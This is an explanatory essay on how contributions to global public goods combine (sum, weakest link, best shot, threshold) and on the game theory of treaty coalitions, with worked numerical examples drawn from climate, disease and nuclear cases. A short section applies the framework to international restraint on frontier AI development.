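# Aggregation rules of global public goods and what they imply for AI restraint

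## Public goods and the rules that combine separate efforts

In economics, a public good is a benefit that is non-excludable, meaning nobody can be kept from enjoying it, and non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Public goods vary in reach. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021), an explainer from the International Monetary Fund, gives a fireworks show as a local example, because anyone within sight can watch it, and national defence as a national one. A global public good benefits people in all countries. Few such goods have both properties fully, but Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, names clean air and disease eradication as among the purest.

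The properties that make these goods widely useful also make them hard to pay for. A country that spends nothing on protecting the ozone layer gets the same protection as the countries that bear the cost. Economists call this free riding. A national government can tax everyone in the country to supply a public good, but no government has that power over states, so a global public good depends on what each state chooses to do.

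How much damage free riding does depends partly on how individual contributions combine. Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good available to everyone was the sum of those contributions. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, dropped that assumption in a 1983 paper and asked what happens when contributions combine in other ways.

### Four aggregation rules

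Brooks retells Hirshleifer's best-known example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Anarchia is a low-lying island, and the sea around it may rise. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, as high as he likes. Water comes in at the lowest point and floods everyone, so the lowest dyke determines how well the whole island is protected, and any height a neighbour adds above that level is wasted.

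At the other extreme, one success is enough to provide the good. Asteroid defence is the usual example, and *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine *Econ Focus*, uses it to explain Hirshleifer's categories. If one country deflects the asteroid, everyone on Earth is safe, and a second interceptor that would also have worked adds nothing.

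The same kind of physical object can follow different rules. The economist Hal Varian illustrates three of them with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If a wall's defence depends on its overall strength, the builders' total labour counts. If the wall is uneven and attackers come over the lowest stretch, the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

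An aggregation rule is the function that turns separate contributions into the amount of the good that everyone gets. Hirshleifer's own name for it was the social composition function, which Sandler (2006) equates with the "aggregation technology" of later economists. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, list it among the four defining properties of a global public good, beside non-rivalry, non-excludability and the range over which the benefits spill. Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n states and G for the amount that every state enjoys. The four rules are then:

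- **Summation good:** G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- **Weakest-link good:** G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- **Best-shot good:** G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- **Threshold good:** G = B if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and G = 0 otherwise, where T is the level that contributions must reach and B is the fixed benefit on reaching it

Suppose five states contribute 5, 3, 3, 2 and 0 units. The sum is 13, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 5, and a threshold good with T = 10 is supplied. The same efforts produce results ranging from no supply to full supply, depending on the rule. The rules also differ in whose behaviour matters. We can see this by changing one state's contribution and holding the others fixed.

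| Contributions | Sum | Minimum | Maximum | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 3, 2, 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 | supplied |
| The state giving 0 gives 1 | 14 | 1 | 5 | supplied |
| The state giving 5 gives 6 | 14 | 0 | 6 | supplied |
| One state giving 3 stops | 10 | 0 | 5 | supplied |
| The state giving 5 stops | 8 | 0 | 3 | not supplied |

Under the sum, every unit adds the same amount to the good, whoever gives it. Under the minimum, four states have contributed 13 units and produced nothing, and only the state that has contributed nothing can improve the outcome. Under the maximum, the 8 units from the three middle states are redundant. Under the threshold of 10, a state giving 3 of the 13 units can withdraw and the good will still be provided. The total is then exactly 10, so if any other contributor withdraws, the good is lost.

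Few real goods fit the minimum or the maximum exactly. Hirshleifer gave a formula for some of the cases in between in a three-page correction (1985) to his paper *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted amounts. If all the weights equal one, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others have zero, the result is the minimum. If the weights fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, the result is a weaker-link good, where the smallest contributions count most but larger ones also count.

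If the five states' contributions are weighted 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, from the smallest contribution to the largest, the good comes to about 2.4, compared with 0 under the strict minimum. An extra unit from the lowest contributor adds a full unit to the good, while one from the highest contributor adds a sixteenth. Reversing the weights, so that the largest contribution gets the full weight, gives a better-shot good, and the same five contributions yield 7.5.

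The economists Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler think these milder forms fit actual cross-border problems better than the strict ones do. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) classes pest eradication and protection against computer viruses as weaker-link goods, and the polio vaccine as a better-shot good. Jonas Salk's and Albert Sabin's vaccines both did good, whereas the strict maximum would imply that the second-best effort was wasted.

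Brooks's more basic complaint is that Anarchia is a poor example of a weakest-link good so long as each islander builds for himself, because an islander can build a dyke around his entire plot, including the inland side. In Brooks's example, two owners split a square island equally. Each has two side-lengths of coast, and the border between the plots is one side-length long. By building three lengths instead of two, an owner can have whatever protection he is willing to pay for, even if his neighbour builds nothing.

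I think he is right about the island, and his point narrows the weakest-link rule without refuting it. The rule holds only where no contributor can afford separate protection. A country can vaccinate its own people against a disease that still circulates abroad, but that is a different good from eradication, which no country can achieve alone. So before applying any of the four formulas to a real case, one has to ask what the contributors could do on their own.

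### Three games

The rules describe what a set of contributions produces. Economists use game theory to predict what states will contribute. Their basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

Three small games appear often in work on public goods. In each, two states decide separately whether to contribute. The table gives their net payoffs, with the first state's payoff listed first.

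| | Prisoners' dilemma | Chicken | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first contributes | −1, 2 | 1, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Only the second contributes | 2, −1 | 3, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Neither contributes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Nash equilibria without randomizing | neither contributes | exactly one contributes | both contribute, or neither does |

The **prisoners' dilemma** is the purest case of free riding. Suppose a contribution costs the giver 3 and is worth 2 to each of two states. Whatever the other does, a state is better off by 1 if it keeps its money. Both therefore contribute nothing and get 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had paid. Scott Barrett (1999) concludes that when states play this game once, with no authority above them, the collective good is lost.

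In **chicken**, each state would like the other to do the work but would rather do it alone than have nobody do it. Two equilibria have one contributor and one free rider, and the states disagree over who should contribute. In a third equilibrium, each state tosses a coin to decide whether to contribute, so a quarter of the time neither does. The numbers in the table come from Arce and Sandler.

The **coordination game** has several equilibria, and each player wants to do what the other does. Brooks takes the version in the table from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer, who use it to represent a weakest-link good. If both states contribute, each gets a benefit of 2, minus 1 for its own contribution. A lone contribution produces no benefit, so neither state can gain by free riding. But a state that expects the other not to contribute does better by not contributing either, so mistrust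 can keep both at zero even though both would prefer the equilibrium in which they contribute.

The payoffs for the prisoners' dilemma and the coordination game differ only in what a state gets by holding back while the other contributes, which is 2 in the prisoners' dilemma and 0 in the coordination game. Because of this difference, cooperation always unravels in the prisoners' dilemma but can sustain itself in the coordination game once it has begun.

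The aggregation rule is a decent first guide to the game states face: the sum suggests the prisoners' dilemma, the minimum suggests coordination, and the maximum suggests something close to chicken. But the game also depends on costs and benefits. The chicken payoffs above, for example, belong to a *weaker-link* good. In Arce and Sandler's example, the first unit is worth 3 to each state, a matching unit from the other state adds only 1 more, and a unit costs 2, so neither state gains by matching the other's contribution. If the first unit is worth 2 instead of 3 and the matched pair is still worth 4, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium, even though the aggregation rule is the same.

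### Barrett's five categories

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies these distinctions to treaties and international institutions, and sorts global public goods into five kinds. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces his summary table. The first four columns below condense that table, and the last adds the aggregation rule that seems to fit each kind best.

| Category | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? | Nearest rule |
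|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The single best effort, by one state or a group | Asteroid defence, knowledge, geoengineering | Not normally | Maximum |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination alone will do | Minimum |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation, ozone protection | Yes | Sum |
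| Mutual restraint | Countries *not* doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, test bans | Yes | None in particular |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for time, oil tankers and cars | No, though participation must pass a threshold | Threshold, loosely |

The first three categories match Hirshleifer's rules, and Anomaly places them on a spectrum by how many states have to take part. A single best effort needs one state, aggregate efforts need some or most, and a weakest-link good needs all of them. A climate agreement can work without Monaco and Montenegro because they emit so little, but polio eradication must include every country where the virus might persist.

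The other two categories fit less well. A country either adopts a standard for oil tankers or doesn't, so there is little to add up. The outcome depends on how many countries adopt it, and once enough have, the rest find it in their own interest to follow. A threshold good need not have this property. For example, a project that works only if states together raise 10 units is a threshold good but involves no standard, and Barrett's scheme has no category for it.

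Mutual restraint is the bigger problem because the label describes a kind of act, abstaining, but doesn't specify how states' abstentions combine or how many states have to abstain. Two of Barrett's own examples seem to combine differently. Fallout from nuclear tests accumulates, so each state that stops testing in the atmosphere makes the air somewhat cleaner whatever the others do, which looks like a sum. The norm against using nuclear weapons in war might not survive a single violation, which looks much more like a minimum. Cutting carbon emissions is also a form of restraint, but Barrett classifies it as aggregate effort.

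This gap matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2016, AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to superintelligent AI, assuming that governments would run its development, and found that different parts of the problem belong in different categories. It classed the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, which one capable country might well supply for everybody. It classed refraining from seizing the benefits for one's own country as mutual restraint, which it expected to be hard.

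AI restraint, meaning slowing, limiting or forgoing the development of more capable frontier AI, also counts as mutual restraint under Barrett's definition, so it is again unclear which aggregation rule applies. The answer determines how many states must take part. If restraint works like the minimum, one holdout can cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint, so an agreement needs every state able to build such systems. If it works like the sum, each state that joins lowers the risk somewhat, so a pact among the largest developers is worth having even if others stay out. If there is a threshold, an agreement has no benefit until it reaches a certain size.

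## Summation goods and why voluntary coalitions stay small

Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard example of a summation good. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne less from Chile slows warming as much as a tonne less from Japan. Any group of countries that cuts its emissions therefore slows warming somewhat, but each country can choose to join the group or free ride on it. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1990s, and in most of their models the group ends up with very few members.

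### The linear public goods game

The simplest model has N identical states, each deciding whether to cut its emissions by one unit. A cut costs the state that makes it 1 and is worth b to every state, including the one that cuts. If m states cut, each of them nets bm − 1, and each of the others gets bm. Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, calls b the marginal per capita return, because it measures how much of each unit spent comes back to the spender.

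The game is a dilemma because bN is above 1 but b is below 1. A cut is worth more to the world than it costs, but the state that makes it gains less than it spends.

If m other states cut, a state nets b(m + 1) − 1 by cutting too and gets bm by not cutting. Cutting therefore changes its payoff by b − 1, which is negative whatever m is. Not cutting is the best reply to anything the others do, so in the only Nash equilibrium no state cuts. With ten states and b = 0.3, a state always loses 0.7 by cutting. In this ten-player prisoners' dilemma, every state gets 0, although each would have netted 2 if all had cut.

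Firms or people in this position could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995) points out that states have no such court. An injured country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining.

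### How many states join

Economists had already met a similar problem among firms. A price-fixing cartel also benefits the sellers that stay out of it, so each firm would rather stay out while others fix prices. In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues worked out a test for whether such a cartel holds together. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) trace the modern theory of environmental treaties back to that test in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*.

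In Barrett's participation game, states decide whether to join a coalition before they decide how much to emit. In the linear version, which Kolstad credits to later papers by Barrett and by Ulph, each state announces whether it is in or out. The members then choose their cuts jointly to maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

We solve the game starting with the second stage, where outsiders face the same choice as before and cut nothing. If the coalition has n members, a cut by one of them costs 1 and gives b to each member, so the group gets back nb. Members cut if nb is at least 1, and since they are identical, either all of them cut or none does. The smallest coalition that cuts anything therefore has k* members, where k* is 1/b rounded up to a whole number. With b = 0.3, 1/b is about 3.3 and k* is 4. Three members would get back only 0.9 for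 each unit they spent.

In the first stage, every state can foresee all this. The table shows what states get from coalitions of different sizes when N = 10 and b = 0.3.

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total gain | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 | 2.7 |

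A coalition of four passes both parts of the test. Economists call it internally stable because if a member left, the remaining three would stop cutting, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0. It is also externally stable because joining would lower an outsider's payoff from 1.2 to 0.5, since its own cut would bring it a benefit of 0.3 at a cost of 1.

Coalitions of more than four states are not internally stable, because each member gains by leaving. A state that leaves a five-state coalition gets 1.2 instead of 0.5 if the other four carry on. The gain from leaving is the same 0.7 at every size up to ten, so a universal treaty would lose members until four were left. Coalitions of fewer than four do nothing, so a state loses nothing by joining one. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) assumes that a state joins when it is indifferent,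 which gives the game a single stable outcome. Without that assumption, an idle treaty with two members could also persist.

The four members stay because each is pivotal, even though an outsider gets six times what a member does. The model also doesn't determine which four states join. The FAO report acknowledges that it isn't obvious how countries would reach such an equilibrium when each would prefer to be outside. It suggests that differences between countries would help, because some gain more from joining than others.

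### Why large coalitions gain little

If b falls to 0.12 and there are still ten states, the world gets back 1.2 for each unit spent, so cooperation is still worthwhile, but only barely. 1/b is about 8.3, so nine states join. Each member nets 0.08 and the one outsider gets 1.08. If a member left, the other eight would get back 0.96 per unit and stop contributing, leaving it with 0. If the outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 1.08 to 0.2. The coalition is stable and includes nearly every state, but the ten states gain only 1.8 in total, out of a possible 2.

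| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable number of members | 4 | 9 |
| Total gain from the treaty | 8 | 1.8 |
| Total gain if all ten cut | 20 | 2 |
| Gain that the treaty misses | 12 | 0.2 |

A voluntary treaty secures a smaller share of the possible gain when there is more to gain from cooperation. Each contributor adds bN − 1 to the world's total, so a stable treaty achieves k*/N of the possible gain. Since k* is roughly 1/b, that share is roughly 1/(bN), where bN is what the world gets back per unit spent. If the world gets back 3, the treaty achieves about a third of the possible gain (40 per cent here, because k* rounds up to a whole state).

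The size of the stable agreement, k*, doesn't depend on the number of states in the world. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) give the example of a contribution that costs 5 and is worth 2 to every player. The stable agreement has three members, whether the game has three players or three hundred. With b = 0.3 and 190 states, four would join and achieve about 2 per cent of the possible gain.

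That calculation keeps each state's benefit fixed as states are added, which may be wrong for the climate. If a cut is worth 3 to the whole world and 190 states share that benefit equally, b is about 0.016 and the stable coalition has 64 members. That is a lot of signatories, but they achieve only about a third of what is possible. In the linear game, "small" is therefore better understood as a share of the states concerned than as a number of members.

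Karp and Simon point out that cheaper abatement can reduce the total gain from a coalition. In the earlier example of ten states with b = 0.3, suppose a new technology lowers the cost of a cut from 1 to 0.85. Three members now find it worthwhile to act, so the fourth is no longer pivotal and leaves. The total gain falls from 8 to 6.45.

States in these examples either make a fixed cut or make none. The FAO report works through a case in which ten countries, again identical, can cut as much as they like, and each further unit costs more than the last. Without a treaty, each country cuts 40 units, because the first units are worthwhile even for a country acting alone, and each nets 3,800. A treaty with three members is stable. The members cut 120 units each and net 4,600, while the outsiders still cut 40 and net 6,200. A fourth member would net only 5,600, less than the 6,200 it gets outside.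 The treaty raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

If one of the three members leaves, the other two keep cutting but reduce their cuts from 120 units to 80, whereas in the linear game cooperation collapses. This reduction is the only punishment available, and it is credible because it is then the best choice for the remaining members. It is also weak, because when many countries share a resource, one departure makes little difference to the rest and gives them little reason to change what they do.

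Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. He reached the same result in a model where countries interact repeatedly and can punish a defector in later rounds, but only with punishments they would not then prefer to call off. In other versions of his model, the stable treaty can have anything from no members to all of them, but it has many only when full cooperation would barely improve on no cooperation. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, also found that stable coalitions exist but that few countries join them. Outside environmental economics, Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, modelled fifteen identical countries deciding how much to vaccinate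 against a disease that crosses their borders, and found a stable coalition of three.

About 150 countries signed the UN climate convention in 1992. This doesn't necessarily contradict the models, which allow for large treaties that change little. The FAO report asks whether the convention merely recorded what its signatories would have done anyway. The number of signatures can't settle that. One would have to compare what the members did with what they would have done without the treaty, and nobody observes the latter directly.

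### The assumptions behind the result

The result assumes a single treaty that any state can join or leave, with no clause requiring a higher number of members and no trade measures against outsiders. It also assumes that members keep their promises. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* cites Barrett's defence of this second assumption, that international custom treats treaties as binding. That custom doesn't stop a state from withdrawing, and as Grabisch and colleagues note, Canada pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

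**Payments between states.** In the ten-state game with b = 0.3, the four members could pay a fifth state to join. The fifth state's cut is worth 0.3 to each of them. If each pays it 0.2, every original member nets 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the newcomer gets 1.3 instead of 1.2. The deal fails because any of the original four can then leave and get 1.2 while the other four continue. Carraro and Siniscalco found that such transfers can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only if countries can commit themselves in some way. A charge of more than 0.7 for leaving would also hold together a coalition of any size from four to ten, and Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can enlarge the stable coalition in their model. But someone would have to collect the charge from a sovereign state that had already decided to leave.

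Each state in Barrett's game assumes that the other members will stay if it leaves. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed instead that one departure would dissolve the whole treaty. All ten states would then stay, since each would get 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. But it is hard to see why the other nine would dissolve a treaty that was still worth 1.7 to each of them.

Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis made an intermediate assumption, that a state considering leaving works out who else would follow. In the ten-state game, this foresight makes a coalition of eight stable as well as the coalition of four. Each of the eight members nets 1.4. If one left, the remaining seven would shrink to four, and the leaver would net 1.2. A coalition of eight produces a total gain of 16, twice that of four, so the pessimistic conclusion that coalitions stay small depends a good deal on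 how far ahead governments look.

Countries differ enormously in what they emit and what they stand to lose. These differences can make large treaties possible, but such treaties may achieve little. Grabisch and colleagues report a finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that large stable coalitions form only if they include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little from warming. These countries contribute little to the common effort, so membership rises much more than abatement does.

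**The shape of abatement costs.** Karp and Simon raise the most damaging objection to the general claim. They prove that a stable coalition has at most three members if each country's benefit rises in proportion to total abatement, each would do some abating alone, and marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises at a steady or increasing rate. Every earlier paper had assumed such cost curves. If a new technology makes marginal cost level off over some range, the stable coalition can be arbitrarily large, even when there is much to gain from cooperation.

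A version of their point holds in the ten-state game. Suppose that each state, besides its one unit at a cost of 1, could cut ten more units at 2.85 each. A coalition of nine would not make these extra cuts, because its members would together gain only 2.7 per unit, but a coalition of ten would gain 3 and make them. The tenth state's decision to join therefore leads to a hundred extra units of cuts. Each member of the full coalition nets 3.5, and one that left would get only 2.7, so universal membership is stable and achieves the whole possible gain of 35. The coalition of four is also stable, however, so states could get stuck there. Whether real abatement costs have the shape needed for a stable full coalition is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

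The basic game requires members to cut as much as is best for the group, which makes joining a heavy burden. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, let members cooperate only partially and find that coalitions can be large and can grow over time. Laboratory evidence for this idea is mixed. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had people play the participation game. When the rules required members to do what was best for the group, few joined and the gains were minor, much as Barrett's theory predicts. Lowering the required contribution didn't attract more members. More people joined when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all, which suggests that players care about helping to set the terms.

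**Self-interest.** Kolstad's review of experiments on the ordinary public goods game, which has no coalition, finds that people who play once contribute much more than the theory predicts, though free riding grows when the game is repeated. In Kolstad's own model, such goodwill makes treaties smaller. States that care somewhat about others will contribute even in a smaller group, so a large coalition can lose more members before the rest give up. Each member is then less likely to be pivotal, which was the only thing that kept it from leaving. Goodwill can also lead states to contribute without a treaty, so a smaller coalition doesn't necessarily mean a smaller total contribution.

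## Weakest-link goods and the need for full participation

Suppose that each state chooses how much effort, from 0 to 10, to put into a weakest-link good. A unit of the good is worth b to each state, and a unit of effort costs the state that makes it c. A state whose own effort is xᵢ then gets

b × min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) − c × xᵢ

Let b be 2 and c be 1. A state's payoff depends on its own effort and on the lowest effort among the others:

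| Own effort | Lowest other effort is 0 | Lowest other effort is 5 | Lowest other effort is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

If all the others choose 5, a state's best reply is also 5. Raising its effort to 6 would lower its payoff by 1, because the minimum would still be 5. Dropping to 4 would also lower its payoff by 1, because it would save 1 in effort but lose 2 in benefit as the good shrank. The same holds at every level, so any effort from 0 to 10 that all states share is a Nash equilibrium. Uneven efforts are never an equilibrium, since a state above the minimum gains by cutting back to it. At a common effort of e, each state nets 2e − e = e, so all states prefer higher equilibria and agree that 10 is best.

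Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove a more general version. Each state has a level of common effort it would pick if it could set one for everyone. The equilibria are the common efforts from zero up to the lowest of these levels.

### From free riding to mistrust

In the summation game with b = 0.3, a state that withheld a unit saved 1 and lost only 0.3. Here it would lose 2, because withholding a unit also lowers the amount of the good the state itself receives, so it has no reason to free ride. Each state's interests also match the group's. Raising the good by one unit takes one unit of effort from each of the ten states and is worth 20 to them together, so the group gets the same two-to-one return as each state.

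Mistrust could keep both states at zero in the two-state coordination game, and it is harder to overcome in a larger group. Suppose the only choices are 0 and 10. A state that chooses 10 nets 10 if all the others do too, and loses 10 if any of them doesn't. It should contribute only if it thinks there is a better than one-half chance that all the others will. With one partner, that takes modest trust. With nine partners who decide independently, each has to be about 93 per cent reliable, and with 189 partners, about 99.6 per cent. A government may also hold back even if it believes that every other government wants the good, because it suspects that one of them doubts another will contribute.

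Hirshleifer suggested that states would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. They would certainly reach it if they moved in turn and could see each other's efforts, since the last state would match the others' effort and the earlier ones could count on that. The outcome is much less certain when they move at the same time. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, argue that even identical players can rationally choose the lowest effort if they allow for small mistakes by others, which is also where laboratory groups tend to end up.

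A larger number of states makes the problem worse, even when every state tries its best. If each of 190 states succeeds with probability 0.99, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 0.15.

| Number of states | Chance that all succeed if each has a 0.99 chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 190 | 0.15 |

At these odds, a state that contributes 1 toward a benefit of 2 expects to lose about 0.70. The benefit would have to be nearly seven times the contribution to justify it. The calculation underestimates the chance that every state succeeds if failures cluster because they have a common cause, such as a global recession, or if states get another try. On average only about two of the 190 states fail, so it makes sense to find and help them. If help rescued nine out of ten failing states, each state's chance of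 success would rise to 0.999 and the chance that all succeed to 0.83.

Governments may also not know each other's costs of effort. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, give the example of two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them wherever the guard is weakest. In their model, each country knows only its own cost. Zero effort is always an equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium is inefficient, because each country holds back in case a partner with higher costs does less and makes its extra effort useless.

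Their formulas show how large the loss can be. Suppose the first bit of the good is worth 1 per unit, further bits are worth steadily less, and costs per unit vary between 0 and 1 with an average of one third.\* In the best equilibrium, two countries supply one third of a unit on average. If they knew each other's costs, they would supply half a unit. With three countries, supply in the best equilibrium falls to zero, although they would supply 0.4 units if they knew each other's costs.

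\*The chance that a country's cost is below any level c is the square root of c.

Reporting costs honestly is an equilibrium in this model. The country with the highest cost sets the level, and it gets the level it wants by being honest. The others want a higher level but can't get it by lying. However, Barbieri and Malueg find that honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium if countries can report only whether their circumstances are favourable, rather than their exact costs.

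### When one state wants less than the others

So far we have assumed that every state wants the same amount of the good, but in practice some want less or can't afford as much. A tax haven profits from the lax rules that other countries want to end, while a poor country may want to control an epidemic as much as anyone but lack the money. Either way, the level that country provides becomes the limit for everybody, because the others gain nothing by going further.

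The others may then do better by helping. Simon Vicary analysed such transfers in 1990, and he and Todd Sandler later compared giving money with giving help in kind (Sandler and Vicary 2001; Vicary and Sandler 2002). Cornes and Hartley explain that under the summation rule, moving income from one contributor to another changes nothing if both still contribute afterwards, because the donor reduces its contribution by the amount of the gift and the recipient increases its own by the same amount. Under the weakest-link rule, a gift to the state that sets the limit can raise the supply for everyone.

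Suppose a state's welfare is the amount of the good multiplied by the income it has left for other things. It then prefers to spend half its income on the good. A rich state with an income of 20 prefers a level of 10, and a poor one with an income of 8 prefers 4, so the supply is 4. The rich state's welfare is 16 × 4 = 64, and the poor state's is 4 × 4 = 16. If the rich state gives the poor one 1.33, the poor state spends half of the gift on the good and the supply rises to 4.67. The rich state matches that level, and its welfare rises to 65.3 while the poor state's rises to 21.8.

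Both states gain, but the gift is small and the supply is still less than half of what the rich state wants. In this example, the rich state gains from giving only if its income is more than twice the poor state's. If it instead helps in kind, by building 1.33 units of protection in the poor state, the poor state cuts its own effort from 4 to 3.33 and the supply is again 4.67. Help in kind is better when the donor can do the work more cheaply, and money is better when the recipient can.

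An unconditional gift also works only if the recipient wants the good. A tax haven would spend the money on something else, so other countries would have to pay it for a specific change in its behaviour, which requires an agreement.

### Treaties between unequal states

In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) apply the weakest-link rule to the participation game from the theory of climate treaties. They find that identical states don't need a treaty if they reach the best equilibrium without one.

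Unequal states do need a treaty to raise the supply of a weakest-link good, but without payments between members, no such treaty is stable. It has to include the state that wants the least, which would have to provide more than it wants and would be better off leaving. With payments, at least one stable treaty raises the supply, and the size of that treaty depends on the way in which the states differ.

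Two groups of five states illustrate this. A state's effort costs it half the square of that effort, so a state that values each unit of the good at 2 would choose an effort of 2 on its own. Treaty members each choose the average of the efforts they would have chosen on their own.

| | One keen state | One reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a unit to each state | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1 |
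| Supply without a treaty | 2 | 1 |
| Supply if all five join | 3 | 3 |
| Total gain if all five join | 2.5 | 10 |
| Can payments make that treaty stable? | Yes | No |

In the first group, raising the supply from 2 to 3 is worth 4.5 to the keen state and costs each of the others 0.5. If the keen state pays each of them 1, all five states end up 0.5 better off. No state wants to leave, because any departure would bring the supply back to 2.

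In the second group, raising the supply from 1 to 3 makes the reluctant state lose 2 and each of the other four gain 3, so the four could afford to compensate it. But if one of them leaves the treaty, the remaining members still raise the supply to 2.875. The state that leaves loses only 0.07 of benefit and avoids its share of the compensation. This brings back the incentive to free ride, because paying the reluctant state is itself a summation good.

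A smaller treaty is stable. If the reluctant state joins with one of the others, which pays it, the supply is 2.25, and it would fall back to 1 if either member left. The three outsiders match 2.25 voluntarily, since each is willing to supply up to 3.5. The two-member treaty achieves 8.6 of the possible gain of 10. It doesn't settle which of the four will pay, though, and each would prefer that another did.

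Caparrós and Finus find that treaties are generally more stable when one or two states want much more than the rest, and less stable when one state wants much less. In the first case, even a treaty of all states can be stable, but the gains tend to be small, as they are in the first group above. Barrett found a similar trade-off for summation goods.

A larger treaty can also be easier to sustain than a smaller one. In a working paper with the same title, Caparrós and Finus (2016) give an example with four states that value the good at 4, 5, 5 and 10. If states can pay each other, a treaty of all four is stable, but a treaty of the first three is not. The state that values the good most has the most reason to pay, so leaving it out removes the main source of money.

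These results rest on the strong assumption that states always coordinate on the best available equilibrium. In the working paper, Caparrós and Finus also consider states that coordinate on worse equilibria as the number of separate decision-makers grows. If a treaty counts as a single decision-maker, even identical states benefit from one, and the only stable treaty includes them all. Caparrós and Finus acknowledge that the assumption nearly guarantees this result.

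Barbieri and Malueg's model has no enforceable payments. Payments would also weaken its case for honesty, because a state that expects compensation for its costs has a reason to exaggerate them.

### Weaker links

Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, treats keeping out foreign pests as a weaker-link good, for which effort above the minimum still counts. Cornes and Hartley use a function that covers such goods along with the sum and the minimum:

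G = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights w are positive, and the exponent ρ sets how easily one state's effort can replace another's. If ρ is 1, the function is a weighted sum. As ρ falls, low efforts matter more, and as ρ goes to minus infinity, the function approaches the lowest effort. The next table uses four states, each with a weight of one quarter, so ρ = 1 gives the average.

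| Efforts | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.50 | 6.13 | 4.57 | 2 |
| The lowest rises to 3 | 6.75 | 6.52 | 5.65 | 3 |
| One of the highest rises to 9 | 6.75 | 6.34 | 4.65 | 2 |
| The lowest falls to 0 | 6.00 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |

At ρ = −1, an extra unit from the lowest-contributing state adds 1.08 to the good, while one from a high-contributing state adds 0.07. The last row matters most for participation. When one state contributes nothing, some of the good remains at ρ = 0.5, but at any negative ρ the good falls to zero. So two goods can both be weaker-link goods even though only one of them needs every state to contribute.

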